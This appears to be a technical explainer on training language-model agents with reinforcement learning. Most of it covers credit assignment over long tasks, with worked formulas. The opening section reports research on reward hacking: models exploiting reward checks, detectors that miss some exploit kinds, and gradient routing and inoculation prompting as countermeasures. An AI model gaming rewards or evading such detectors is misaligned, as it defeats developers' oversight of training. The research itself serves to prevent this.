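A flagged exploit keeps its full reward, so avoiding the detector earns the model no extra reward. The group's average reward excludes flagged attempts, because their high rewards would make the advantages of honest attempts too low. The model also needs training without the forget adapter, because people will use it that way. In the main experiment, 64 of every 1,088 attempts used only the retain adapter, in a separate coding environment without exploits.

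Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on the number puzzle from *Countdown-Code*, with Qwen3-8B and a detector that recognised only one of three kinds of exploit.

| Training | Attempts with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | about 26% |
| Two adapters, one deleted, but no routing | about 22% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% |

GRAFT also raised the share of puzzles the model solved honestly, by 16 percentage points according to the paper's text or 19 according to a table in its appendix. The best alternatives did about as well on this measure. In a variant where only half the puzzles allowed exploits, inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both exploits and honest solutions.

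GRAFT also prevented the kinds of exploit that the detector could not recognise, which is surprising because those could still update the retain adapter. One reason is that the model hardly ever tried them in this experiment, since the recognised exploit already earned full reward. Ward and colleagues suggest two other possible reasons. The forget adapter may make all exploits more probable, so that each one causes a smaller update, as in inoculation prompting. It may also absorb most of what the model learns from an unflagged exploit. They consider the evidence for both limited.

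#### Costs and failures

Ward and colleagues also tried GRAFT in six simple environments with a model of only 135 million parameters. In one, the model answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and could earn extra reward by adding words like "actually". GRAFT led to fewer exploits than penalties did, even when the detector flagged only a tenth of the exploits it could recognise. But the model was often worse at the actual task. Honest attempts update both adapters, so deleting one may remove useful skills. Exploits also keep earning full reward, which can leave too few honest attempts to train the retain adapter. In one version of a sorting task, the model attempted the exploit on every problem and never learned to sort.

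Practice without the forget adapter was essential in some of these environments. When the researchers left it out, performance fell almost to zero in two of the six environments and below its starting level in another. Leaving it out made no significant difference on the number puzzle.

GRAFT also depends on which exploits the detector recognises. In an environment with addition problems, the researchers swapped the recognised and unrecognised exploits, and the trained model then used exploits about 60 percent of the time. What the forget adapter had learned from the recognised exploits did not carry over to the unrecognised ones.

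The largest test used imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Qwen3-32B was trained on records of command-line tasks. Half of the records contained exploits, and only a fifth of those exploits were labeled. When asked to cheat on 99 new tasks, the trained model never did. Qwen3-32B without this training cheated on roughly 30 percent, as did a model trained on data with every exploit removed. Without the request to cheat, most methods had rates below about 5 percent, and the differences between them were unclear. Each method had only one training run, and developers sometimes want a model to follow an instruction to look for exploits.

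### Assumptions and scale

| Method | What it needs | Largest use in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Penalising or dropping | A detector that catches most exploits of every kind, with few false alarms | Xiaomi's training of MiMo-V2.6, which cancelled the reward for confirmed exploits |
| Inoculation prompting | No detector during training, but enough knowledge of the exploit to describe it | Anthropic's training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview |
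| Gradient routing | A detector that catches some exploits, and exploits similar enough for the forget adapter to cover the rest | A model with 8 billion parameters |

Gradient routing can work with a weaker detector than the other methods can, but it has been tested the least. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments in which penalties fail, so their results don't show how often a developer would need the method. Their detectors followed simple rules, so the results also don't show how the method would work with a model as the judge. Another drawback is that false alarms send what the model learns from honest work to the adapter that the developer will delete.

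The controlled comparisons also used much shorter tasks than most agents perform. In the reinforcement learning experiments with Qwen3-4B and the number puzzle, each attempt was a single response. An exploit might take five steps of a 200-step coding attempt, but each of these methods penalises, drops, re-prompts or routes the whole attempt, including any useful work in the other 195 steps.

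## Why one reward at the end of a long task teaches so little

Even when an attempt is honest, an outcome reward applies to all of it, regardless of which steps decided the result. *Long-horizon credit assignment* is working out how much each step contributed when the reward comes many steps later.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks. According to the survey, a single final reward becomes "sparser and noisier per step" as tasks get longer, so researchers have tried to produce a signal for every step. The survey describes the same trend in testing, where one pass or fail at the end of a long task reveals little about what went wrong.

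In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023) measure this problem by *credit assignment length*, the number of steps that must pass before the best action has earned more reward than its alternatives. With only an outcome reward, the first step's credit assignment length is the length of the whole attempt. On the generated websites with a reward for progress, adding the right product to the cart earns reward immediately, so the length for that step is one.

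Attempts differ enormously in length. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives these typical ranges:

| Kind of task | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Text-based household chores and online shopping | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Fixing bugs in real programs | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
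| Operating a desktop computer | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

### Exploration, memory and cost

Long tasks cause other difficulties that are easy to confuse with credit assignment, such as *exploration*, the problem of succeeding at all. Pignatelli and colleagues explain the difference with a game in which the player has to pick up a key and, much later, use it to open a door with a reward behind it. Exploration has to produce an attempt that does both. Credit assignment then has to establish that picking up the key mattered, although it earned no reward at the time. If the training data contains enough successes and the model still doesn't improve, the problem is credit assignment. How many successes are enough is an open question, but as a rule of thumb, some developers want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent.

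*Memory* is the ability to use information from earlier in the attempt. Ni and colleagues used simple mazes to test it separately from credit assignment. In one maze, the player needed a fact from up to 1,500 steps earlier, but the reward came right after the choice that used it. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned this well, but they brought no improvement on tasks where an early action was rewarded only much later. The result shows that one ability can improve without the other. It doesn't show how good today's language models are at either, because these networks were small and lacked a language model's prior training.

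Memory limits can make credit assignment worse. *LexiHorizon* (2026), a paper on training search agents, points out that an attempt that runs out of context before giving an answer never receives the final reward, however good its early steps were. To address this, it lengthens the context and keeps only the recent tool outputs in full.

The third difficulty is that long attempts take a lot of computation. *Long-MDR* (2026) reports that early in training, extra steps mostly made failed attempts longer, so its training starts with a low limit on tool use and raises it to 75 rounds as the model improves. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a long fixed limit helped a model trained by group comparison on AppWorld, where tasks involve several applications, but hurt it on the tool-use benchmark BFCL, where training became unstable.

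### The same number at every step

Training tries to change the model's weights in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. This direction is the *policy gradient*. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a language model, but a single attempt of *T* steps gives an estimate:

estimate = (*R* − *b*) × [∇log π(*a*₁|*s*₁) + ∇log π(*a*₂|*s*₂) + … + ∇log π(*a*_T|*s*_T)]

*R* is the outcome reward and *b* is the baseline, such as the group's average reward. π(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to action *a*ₜ, where *s*ₜ is everything that had happened up to that point. Each ∇log π is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely. Because (*R* − *b*) is outside the brackets, the same number multiplies every step.

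The estimate is still correct on average. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) notes this for the version without a baseline, and adding a fixed baseline doesn't change it. Most of the errors from equal credit cancel over enough attempts, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they write that it "systematically mis-attributes" success and failure. The main issue is how many attempts it takes for the errors to cancel.

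Suppose a task has 100 steps, and at each one the model picks between two options with equal probability. Only the first choice affects whether the model passes, which it does 60 percent of the time with one option and 40 percent with the other. Over many attempts, 60 percent of the updates to the first choice favour the better option, while the updates to the other 99 choices cancel out. But in any single attempt, each of those 99 choices gets as large an update as the first.

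If the task were only the first choice, the random part of the update would shrink to the size of the useful part after about 24 attempts. Adding the 99 irrelevant choices raises that to about 2,500. This calculation assumes that each choice has its own weight. In a language model, all the choices share weights, so random changes from irrelevant steps can also disturb what the model has learned about the important one.

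*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) shows that the variance of the estimate grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps if the steps' contributions are uncorrelated. Wei and colleagues prove that it can't grow faster than that when rewards are between 0 and 1 and each step has limited influence on the weights, but it can grow more slowly. Zhang's survey states in one place that the signal-to-noise ratio is about 100 times worse over 100 steps, and in another that no multiplier based on length alone holds everywhere. The second claim is safer, because the noise also depends on how uncertain the model is at each step.

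### Telling two choices apart

Suppose an agent can begin a repair either by reproducing the bug or by reading the code, and a developer wants to know which is better. The usual formula for comparing two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, gives the number of attempts needed for each choice:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where none exists to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. If the success rates are 60 and 40 percent, the comparison takes about 94 attempts per choice. If they are 51 and 49 percent, it takes about 9,800, because a difference one tenth the size needs roughly a hundred times as many attempts.

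Most choices in a long task probably resemble the second case. A success rate can't go above 100 percent, so a hundred separate steps can't each add 20 points to it. Zhang's survey describes rare exceptions that decide much of the outcome, such as the choice of a debugging strategy, and calls them *bifurcation points*. Their large effects should make them easier to learn, but the outcome reward doesn't indicate which steps they are.

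Training doesn't need the 9,800 attempts that this test does. It can improve without 80 percent power, as long as its updates go in the right direction more often than not. The same attempts also provide evidence about every choice, so a 200-step task doesn't need 200 separate experiments. Still, the 9,800 figure shows how little evidence a group of eight or 64 attempts provides about a small effect.

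### When almost every attempt fails

The comparison above assumed that about half the attempts succeed, but the success rate falls as tasks get longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a model gets each step right with probability *p* and that any mistake fails the whole task, so the model finishes a task of *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*.

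If the model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it finishes 37 percent of 100-step tasks but only 0.7 percent of 500-step tasks. A group of 64 attempts at the longer task has a 66 percent chance of containing no successes, and every advantage is then zero. This is a failure of exploration, so no method of dividing the outcome reward among the steps can fix it.

Even a group with one success provides a poor training signal. The successful attempt has an advantage of +7.9, and the update applies it to all 500 steps, including any detours. Each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.13 and contains about five mistakes on average, so the update makes about 495 correct steps slightly less likely along with the five wrong ones. A pass or fail also provides at most one bit of information, when both are equally likely. At a success rate of 0.7 percent, it provides about 0.06 bits for all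 500 steps.

An environment that is useless for training one model can be productive for a slightly better one. A model that gets 99.9 percent of steps right finishes 61 percent of the 500-step tasks, and nearly every group of attempts contains both passes and fails.

Real agents don't follow the formula closely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and had them keep a running total, with one new word at each turn. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, almost never got the first turn wrong, but in more than half its runs it made a mistake within 15 turns. Accuracy at each turn fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps.

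In practical work, many mistakes can be corrected. A coding agent that mistypes a command gets an error message and tries again, so the 1 percent in the formula should include only the mistakes it never corrects. Chen and colleagues treat the independence of errors as a useful starting assumption rather than a law. They cite a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went off course and rarely recovered.

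### What one comparison costs

All of these numbers get worse as tasks get longer. If an attempt at a mathematics problem takes a minute, a group of 64 attempts takes about one agent-hour. If each attempt takes eight hours, the group takes 512 agent-hours. Running the attempts in parallel shortens the wait to eight hours but doesn't reduce the total computation. A run of 100 rounds, about as many as the DeepChem model had, would last at least 33 days unless the developer started new attempts before the old ones had finished.

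Telling apart the two choices with success rates of 60 and 40 percent would take about 1,500 agent-hours. Telling apart the choices at 51 and 49 percent would take about 157,000 agent-hours, or 18 years of continuous work by one agent.

### Discounting

A traditional way to reduce the noise is *discounting*, which gives a step less credit the further it comes before the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a step *k* steps before the reward receives 0.99^*k* of the credit. The estimate becomes less noisy because distant steps hardly count.

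Salimans and colleagues say discounting plays a critical role in training programs to play Atari games, and explain that it works when the effects of actions are short-lived. When effects last, it biases the estimate. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the first step of a 1,000-step attempt receives only about 0.00004 of the final reward. In the DeepChem task, the final `submit` command would get the most credit, and the search that found the faulty function would get less than anything that came after it. Pignatelli and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of methods that rely on recency, which reinforce actions close to a success even when an earlier action was responsible.

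A discount factor nearer to 1 avoids this problem but gives up most of the benefit of discounting. At 0.999, the first of 1,000 steps keeps 37 percent of its credit, but its noise returns too. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a ByteDance method for training agents, formulates long tasks with no discount.

### Learned value estimates

The other classical remedy is a critic, the second network that estimates at each point how likely the attempt is to succeed. A perfect critic would solve credit assignment, because each step is credited with the change in that estimate. Suppose the estimate is 30 percent before the model finds the faulty function and 55 percent afterwards. The search that found it gets an advantage of 25 percentage points. If the model next reads an irrelevant file and the estimate doesn't move, that step gets an advantage of zero.

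Real critics have to learn from the same scarce outcomes. If 0.7 percent of attempts succeed, a critic that predicts failure everywhere is almost always right, but it can't distinguish a good step from a bad one. The success rates it has to predict also change as the policy changes during training. *VinePPO* (2024) compared a critic's predictions with the true success rates on mathematics problems and found them biased. *FOCUS* (2026) reports similar inaccuracy in long tasks. It adds that the direct alternative, resuming many times from a midpoint to measure how often the model succeeds, takes a lot of computation.

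Running a critic also takes more compute as tasks get longer, since a critic for a coding agent has to read attempts of 100,000 tokens or more. But *SAPO* (2026) points out that methods without a critic need more attempts and can't apply what they learn about one situation to similar ones.

Wei and colleagues express the trade-off in a formula. The closeness of an update to the true policy gradient, where 1 is a perfect match in direction, is approximately

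*c* / √(1 + ν/*B*)

*B* is the number of attempts in the batch, and ν measures the noise. *c* measures how closely the update would point in the right direction with an unlimited batch, so bias lowers it.

For the 100-step example, ν is about 2,500 without a critic, and *c* is 1. Suppose a critic lowers ν to 100 but its bias lowers *c* to 0.7. With 64 attempts, the match is 0.44 with the critic and 0.16 without it. With 10,000 attempts, it is 0.70 with the critic and 0.89 without it, because a larger batch reduces noise but doesn't correct the critic's bias.

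A developer can choose how much the estimate relies on the critic's later predictions instead of the final reward. At the setting Wei and colleagues tested that relies on those predictions most, the final reward has a weight of only about 0.00005 at the first step of a long attempt, nearly as small as with a discount of 0.99 over 1,000 steps. At the setting that relies on them least, the weight is about 0.5, which reduces the bias but brings back much of the noise.

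### Why outcome rewards work anyway

Training with only an outcome reward often works on long tasks, although these calculations seem to imply that it should fail. The DeepChem model nearly doubled its success rate this way, in attempts of up to 80 steps, and the same approach has taught models to solve competition problems in answers of more than 20,000 tokens.

Part of the explanation is that a pretrained model has few real decisions to make. After it has written the first half of a familiar command, it is nearly certain of the rest. ByteDance's researchers prove that the average squared size of a token's contribution to the update, measured at the model's output, is

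1 − Σ*p*²

where the sum runs over the probabilities *p* of all possible next tokens. For a token that the model chooses between two equally likely options, this is 0.5. If one option has a probability of 99 percent and the other 1 percent, it is 0.02. The researchers regard this as a drawback, because training barely reinforces steps that are both confident and correct. But it also means that predictable tokens add little noise, and an attempt of 20,000 tokens can behave like one with far fewer decisions.

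Pretraining also solves much of the exploration problem. A model that can already search a project and run its tests will sometimes fix the bug, whereas a network that started with random commands almost never would.

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious explanation in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*. In a transformer, each token can draw directly on the model's internal representation of every earlier token. When training calculates an update, information about later tokens flows back along the same connections. Asadulaev and colleagues argue that this backward flow approximates what a critic would provide, and does so more accurately when the model is more certain of its tokens.

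Their argument is about the average direction of the update, which was already correct, so it doesn't show that a few attempts are enough. They also treat the model's output as one continuous text. In an agent's attempt, the results of commands come from outside the model, and the calculation can't pass back through a program that ran the tests. The limit they prove on the error also adds a term for every later token, so it is weaker for long attempts.

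The remaining explanation is averaging across attempts, since group comparison exactly cancels the effect of some irrelevant steps. If all eight attempts open with the same command, the advantages for that command add up to zero, and the update leaves it nearly unchanged. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that group comparison implicitly gives credit to individual steps in this way. Group comparison helps less in long tasks because attempts soon diverge, and later steps have no exact counterpart in the rest of the group.

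The effects of steps that differ between attempts have to cancel out over many tasks instead. Wei and colleagues tested how well this works in more than 1,200 training runs. They measured a form of group comparison against a critic on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged figure run, and gave a reward only at the end. The table shows the results against a critic that relies moderately on its own predictions.

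| Steps per attempt | Group comparison on the pendulum | Group comparison on the running figure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ahead from 4 attempts per update | Ahead from 16 |
| 25 | Ahead from 1,024 | Level from 16,384 |
| 200 | Level from 65,536 | Still behind at 65,536 |

Averaging works, but the number of attempts it needs rises steeply with task length. The exact figures come from tiny networks with no pretraining, so they don't carry over to language models. Wei and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in language models. On single-response mathematics problems, group comparison matched the same kind of critic at 1,024 attempts per update. For agents that worked at a command line for up to 64 turns, it did so at 2,048, though each agent setting had only one training run. Once it matched the critic, it also needed less computing.

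So the objection is right that outcome rewards can teach long tasks if the model already succeeds fairly often and the developer can run large batches. Longer tasks make both conditions harder to meet. If each attempt takes eight hours, a batch of 2,048 attempts would take more than 16,000 agent-hours for a single update.

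## Methods for giving credit to individual steps

A developer who can't run thousands of eight-hour attempts per update has to learn more from each attempt. Zhang's survey counts 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, that divide credit among the parts of a language model's answers or attempts, and classes 31 of them as methods for agents. Most estimate how much a step changes the chance of success, which is what a perfect critic would supply. They base the estimate on other attempts that reached the same situation, the known outcome, the model's own confidence or assessment, a separately trained model, or extra runs that start partway through an attempt.

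Suppose an agent has to buy a particular kettle from an online shop in ten steps. The first three steps lead to a page of search results. In step 4 the agent chooses between two similar kettles and picks the right one a quarter of the time. In the last six steps it enters an address and pays, always without mistakes. The attempt passes if the agent chose the right kettle.

In a group of eight attempts, two pass. Group comparison gives every step of those two an advantage of +1.73 and every step of the other six −0.58. Only step 4 determined whether an attempt passed, but the update also makes 54 faultless steps in the failed attempts less likely.

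### Comparing steps taken from the same state

All eight attempts reached the same results page, so a training procedure can compare what the agent did there. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, present a method called GiGPO that looks for such coincidences. It searches a group of attempts for states that occur more than once, such as the same web page or the same room in a game. All the steps taken from one state form a step group, and each of them gets a second advantage:

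step advantage = (return − mean return of the step group) / standard deviation of the step group

total advantage = attempt advantage + ω × step advantage

The return is the reward the attempt later earned, discounted for the number of steps in between. Feng and colleagues set the weight ω to 1.

The discount matters when an attempt visits a page twice. In one of their examples, an agent opens the second product in a list, goes back, opens the first product and buys it. In another attempt, the agent moves to the next page of results and never finds the product. All three choices start from the same page. Opening the first product gets the highest return, opening the second gets a slightly lower one because the reward comes later, and moving to the next page gets nothing. Ordinary group comparison would have given opening the second product as much credit as opening the first. Zhang's survey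 describes an "echo trap" in which agents trained with equal credit settle into repeating the same actions.

In the kettle task, the right choice at step 4 gets a step advantage of +1.73 and the wrong one gets −0.58. After that, both attempts on the right kettle's pages earn 1 and all six on the other kettle's pages earn 0, so the returns within each step group are equal and the step advantages are zero. The right choice gets a total advantage of +3.46, while the six steps after it keep the attempt's +1.73. GiGPO therefore gives the decisive step twice the weight of the later ones but does not remove the undeserved credit.

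Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. They averaged three training runs and tried two ways of scaling the advantages. With the better one, a model with 7 billion parameters completed 90.8 percent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6 percent after ordinary group comparison, and 75.2 instead of 66.1 percent of WebShop tasks. The gains were similar for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The extra calculations took about half a second in a training round of six minutes. (The paper puts this at under 0.002 percent of the time, but its own figures give 0.15 percent.)

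GiGPO depends on states that recur. In ALFWorld, more than 65 percent of states recurred, partly because a poorly trained agent wanders in circles. Two coding agents that have each edited several files will seldom reach the same project state. If no state recurs, every step advantage is zero and GiGPO becomes ordinary group comparison.

Two states can also look the same but differ in something the agent can't see. Zhang proves that this can make it impossible to tell even whether a step helped or did harm. In the proof, the agent's choice always coincides with a hidden condition, so the same record of text, actions and rewards fits both a world where the choice is good and one where it is bad. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* reduces a milder form of the problem by also comparing the steps that led up to each state and computing a separate advantage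 for each degree of agreement between them.

#### Mixing attempt-level and step-level credit

A step group may contain only two or three steps, which makes its average unreliable, while the attempt-level advantage is steadier but the same for every step. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents GACA, which chooses the balance between them separately at each step:

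advantage = (1 − λ) × attempt advantage + λ × step advantage

λ = 0.5 + 0.25*c*, up to a maximum of 1

Here *c* measures how improbable the model's text was at that step, relative to the average for the attempt. At a step of average surprise, *c* is 1 and the step advantage has a weight of 0.75. If a step is twice as surprising, only the step advantage counts. The reasoning is that surprising text suggests the model had real alternatives, and comparing alternatives is most useful where they lead to different results.

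In the kettle task, a payment step of average surprise would get +0.43, a quarter of the +1.73 for the right choice. A fixed weight of 0.75 would do the same, so the benefit of adapting the weight has to come from messier tasks. The paper tested this on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Weight on the step advantage | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 0 (attempt advantage only) | 85.9% |
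| 1 (step advantage only) | 84.6% |
| 0.5 at every step | 93.1% |
| 0.75 at every step | 92.4% |
| Adapted to each step | 96.9% |
| Adapted, then shuffled among the steps of each attempt | 88.5% |

Both fixed mixtures in the table beat either advantage alone by more than six points, and Feng and colleagues also found that removing either one lowered performance. The further gain from adapting the weight is less certain, because it amounts to about five of the 128 test tasks and comes from only one training run. When Feng and colleagues repeated GiGPO training with a model of this size, the standard deviation between runs was 1.7 to 4.7 points.

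### Judging a step once the outcome is known

In 2019 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed *hindsight credit assignment*, which asks how much more likely a step looks once the outcome is known:

hindsight ratio = *h*(*a* | *s*, outcome) / π(*a* | *s*)

π is the probability that the policy gave to action *a* in state *s*, and *h* is the probability of the same action among attempts that ended with this outcome. The agent picks the right kettle in 25 percent of all attempts but in 100 percent of successful ones, so the ratio for that choice is 4. For the wrong kettle it is 0. For the other nine steps, which are equally common in passes and fails, it is 1. Multiplying the reward by this ratio concentrates the credit on step 4.

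The difficulty is estimating *h*. The original method trains a separate model to predict it, which is hard when an action can be any text. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own model instead. Its method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. This takes about 8 percent of the training time because the model processes the attempt again without generating text.

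HCAPO then divides each step's score by the average score in the attempt, which it uses in place of π. Given that the attempt succeeded, choosing the right kettle looks almost certain. Clicking "pay" also looks almost certain, as it did before the outcome was known. Both steps therefore get a score and a ratio near 1, although the true ratios are 4 and 1. HCAPO is better suited to finding steps that still look odd in hindsight, such as detours. In line with this, agents trained with HCAPO took about 5.8 steps per WebShop task, compared with 7.8 after group comparison. In a failed attempt, the ratio can't separate good steps from bad ones because it multiplies a reward of zero.

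The 7-billion-parameter model trained with HCAPO completed 91.4 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8 percent of WebShop tasks. Tan and colleagues list GiGPO at 72.8 percent on WebShop, but that is the score of the weaker of its two variants. The stronger variant scored 75.2 percent, so HCAPO and GiGPO are roughly level on WebShop.

#### Replacing hindsight with success rates

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, show that there is sometimes no need to estimate *h* at all. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given success is

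*h* = π × P(success after the action) / P(success before it)

Dividing both sides by π gives

hindsight ratio = P(success after the action) / P(success before it)

This is exact if an action in a given state always has the same result and the chance of success depends only on the current state. The right kettle raises the chance of success from 25 to 100 percent, so the ratio is again 4. GraphHCA takes the logarithm of this ratio, so the credit for a step is the change in the logarithm of the success rate. A perfect critic would supply the same two success rates, so in these tasks assigning credit from a known outcome requires the same information as predicting the outcome.

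GraphHCA gets the success rates by counting:

1. It merges a group's attempts into one map, in which identical states become a single point and each step is an arrow to the next state.
2. It gives successful endings a value of 1 and failed endings a value of 0.
3. It sets every other state's value to 0.95 times the average value of the states its arrows lead to, weighted by how often the agent took each arrow, and repeats this until the values settle. The factor of 0.95 makes detours cost something.
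4. It calculates the credit for each step and standardises it among the steps that leave the same state.

Like GiGPO, it adds the result to the attempt advantage. The table compares the two step advantages in the kettle task, with the value for a passing attempt listed before the value for a failing one.

| Steps | Attempt advantage | GiGPO's step advantage | GraphHCA's step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
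| 1–3 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +1.73 / −0.58 | 0 / 0 |
| 4 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 5–10 | +1.73 / −0.58 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

GiGPO and GraphHCA differ in how they credit the first three steps. GiGPO uses the result of each attempt, so the credit for these steps depends partly on luck in the later choice. If all eight attempts click the same link, the advantages for the click add up to zero, but the reasoning that the model wrote before the click differs, and the update favours whatever it wrote in the two attempts that happened to succeed. GraphHCA uses the success rate of the page that the click leads to, which is the same for all eight attempts.

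GraphHCA scored best or tied for best among the methods that Zhu and colleagues compared, with the larger model reaching 96.9 percent on ALFWorld and 82.4 percent on WebShop. The WebShop lead is negligible, since GiGPO scored 82.0 percent. In a more informative test, each state took the value of its best successor instead of the average, and the smaller model's ALFWorld score fell from 95.7 to 90.1 percent. This supports counting how often each route succeeds, rather than only whether some route does. GraphHCA still needs recurring states, and real websites and servers don't always respond to the same action in the same way.

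### The model's own confidence and judgement

Some methods need no matching states because they take their information from the model. ByteDance's Wang and colleagues, who proved that updates are naturally small at steps where the model is confident, built a method called *entropy-modulated policy gradients* to counteract this. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty, and it is highest when many next tokens are about equally likely. The method multiplies the attempt's advantage at each step by

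*g* = exp(−*k* × *H*) / (average of exp(−*k* × *H*) over the batch)

where *H* is the step's entropy on a normalised scale and *k* sets the strength. If half of the steps have an *H* of 0 and half have an *H* of 1, and *k* is 1, the confident steps get a factor of 1.46 and the uncertain ones 0.54. The method also adds a small bonus for a step that leaves the model more certain about what to do next.

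A model can be least confident at the step that matters most. In the kettle task, the only uncertain step is the choice of kettle, and the formula would shrink the update there. Zhang's survey describes a method called CARL that does the opposite. It updates only the steps with high entropy, on the assumption that these are the real decisions, and it matched full training with 72 percent fewer gradient updates. GACA also treats surprising steps as the important ones. Damping uncertain steps may still help by keeping noisy updates from destabilising training, but that is a different benefit from finding the decisive step. The gains were also small on ALFWorld. In the results Tan and colleagues collected, the larger model scored 78.5 percent with entropy modulation and 77.6 percent with plain group comparison. On WebShop the difference was about three points.

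#### Asking the model which steps mattered

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026) has the model itself name the important steps. The agents answer questions that take many searches, such as when a woman named Catherine died, where the question identifies her only through an actor's birthplace. When the record of searches grows too long, the model replaces it with a summary and cites the earlier steps that supplied the key evidence.

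A model could cite every step, so Yin and colleagues check its citations against the other attempts in the group. They treat two searches as the same step if their results overlap substantially. A cited step in a passing attempt gets a larger advantage, unless a failing attempt also cites it. The increase is greater if at least two passing attempts and no failing ones cite the step. In a failing attempt, a cited step gets a stronger penalty if at least two failing attempts and no passing ones cite it. Steps that no attempt cites keep the attempt's ordinary advantage.

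On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard search questions, this training beat the best competing method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test set has only 83 questions, so these leads are about seven and five questions. Chance is a less likely explanation because this training also led by nearly five points on two other search tests, GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch.

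A model can also assess its own progress while it works. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a short assessment before every action, and training converts it into a reward of +0.1, 0 or −0.1. The reward is off for the first 40 rounds, while the assessments are still poor. It then rises to full strength and fades out before the end of training, so that the final policy depends on the real outcome.

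With the 7-billion-parameter model, WebShop success rose from 65.6 to 80.5 percent. But when the model wrote the assessments without being rewarded for them, success still reached 76.6 percent, so most of the gain came from writing the assessments. The method adds up the rewards over each whole attempt before comparing attempts, so every step in an attempt still receives the same advantage. It can rank two failed attempts by how promising they looked, but it doesn't identify which step made either one fail.

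### Process reward models

A *process reward model* is a separate model that scores each step. For mathematics problems, developers can produce its training data by continuing a solution several times from each step and recording how often the continuations reach the right answer. For an agent, each continuation requires running the environment again.

AgentPRM, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, avoids this by learning from the attempts that the developer already has. It estimates the value *V* of each state, meaning the reward to expect from there, and after every step it moves the estimate a little towards the value of the next state:

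new *V*(*s*ₜ) = *V*(*s*ₜ) + α × [*r*ₜ + γ*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)]

Here *r*ₜ is any reward for the step itself, γ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate. In the earlier example of a critic, finding the faulty function raises the estimate from 30 to 55 percent. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discount, the update raises the first estimate from 30 to 32.5 percent. Over many attempts, these updates carry information from the final reward back to earlier steps. AgentPRM needed about an eighth as much data as a process reward model trained on continuations.

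This is the same procedure that trains a critic, and it has the same weaknesses. Results from Feng and colleagues suggest that these weaknesses depend heavily on the model. On ALFWorld, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a critic reached 54.4 percent, compared with 72.8 percent for group comparison. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the critic did slightly better than group comparison, at 80.4 percent to 77.6 percent.

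Steps can be easier to score when the scoring model has information that the agent lacks. SWEET-RL, from researchers at Meta, gives the scoring model the correct answer and the rest of the attempt during training. Many generated tasks come with a reference solution that could be used this way. Still, an agent's steps are harder to score than lines of algebra. The value of a search query depends on what it returns, and a sensible query can return nothing. Scoring each step also adds another reward that a model can learn to exploit.

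### Subgoals and restarts

A developer can shorten a long task instead of dividing the credit for it. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right and can't correct its mistakes passes a 500-step task 0.7 percent of the time. If the developer splits the task into five equal stages, each with its own check, the agent passes each stage 37 percent of the time. Nearly every group then contains both passes and fails, and each reward covers a fifth as many steps. The later stages have to start with the earlier work already done, and the developer can take these starting points from a reference solution or from successful attempts.

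The websites generated by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues use subgoals in this way, with database conditions that mark partial progress. Writing such conditions takes knowledge of the task, so some methods try to find its structure automatically. Among the methods from 2026 in Zhang's survey, SCRL builds smaller problems with checkable answers from a larger reasoning problem and uses them to credit parts of a solution. PilotRL trains in three stages, giving credit first to the parts of a plan, then to the steps that carry out each part, and finally to tokens. Zhang expects layered methods of this kind to suit very long tasks best, but notes that most have only two layers.

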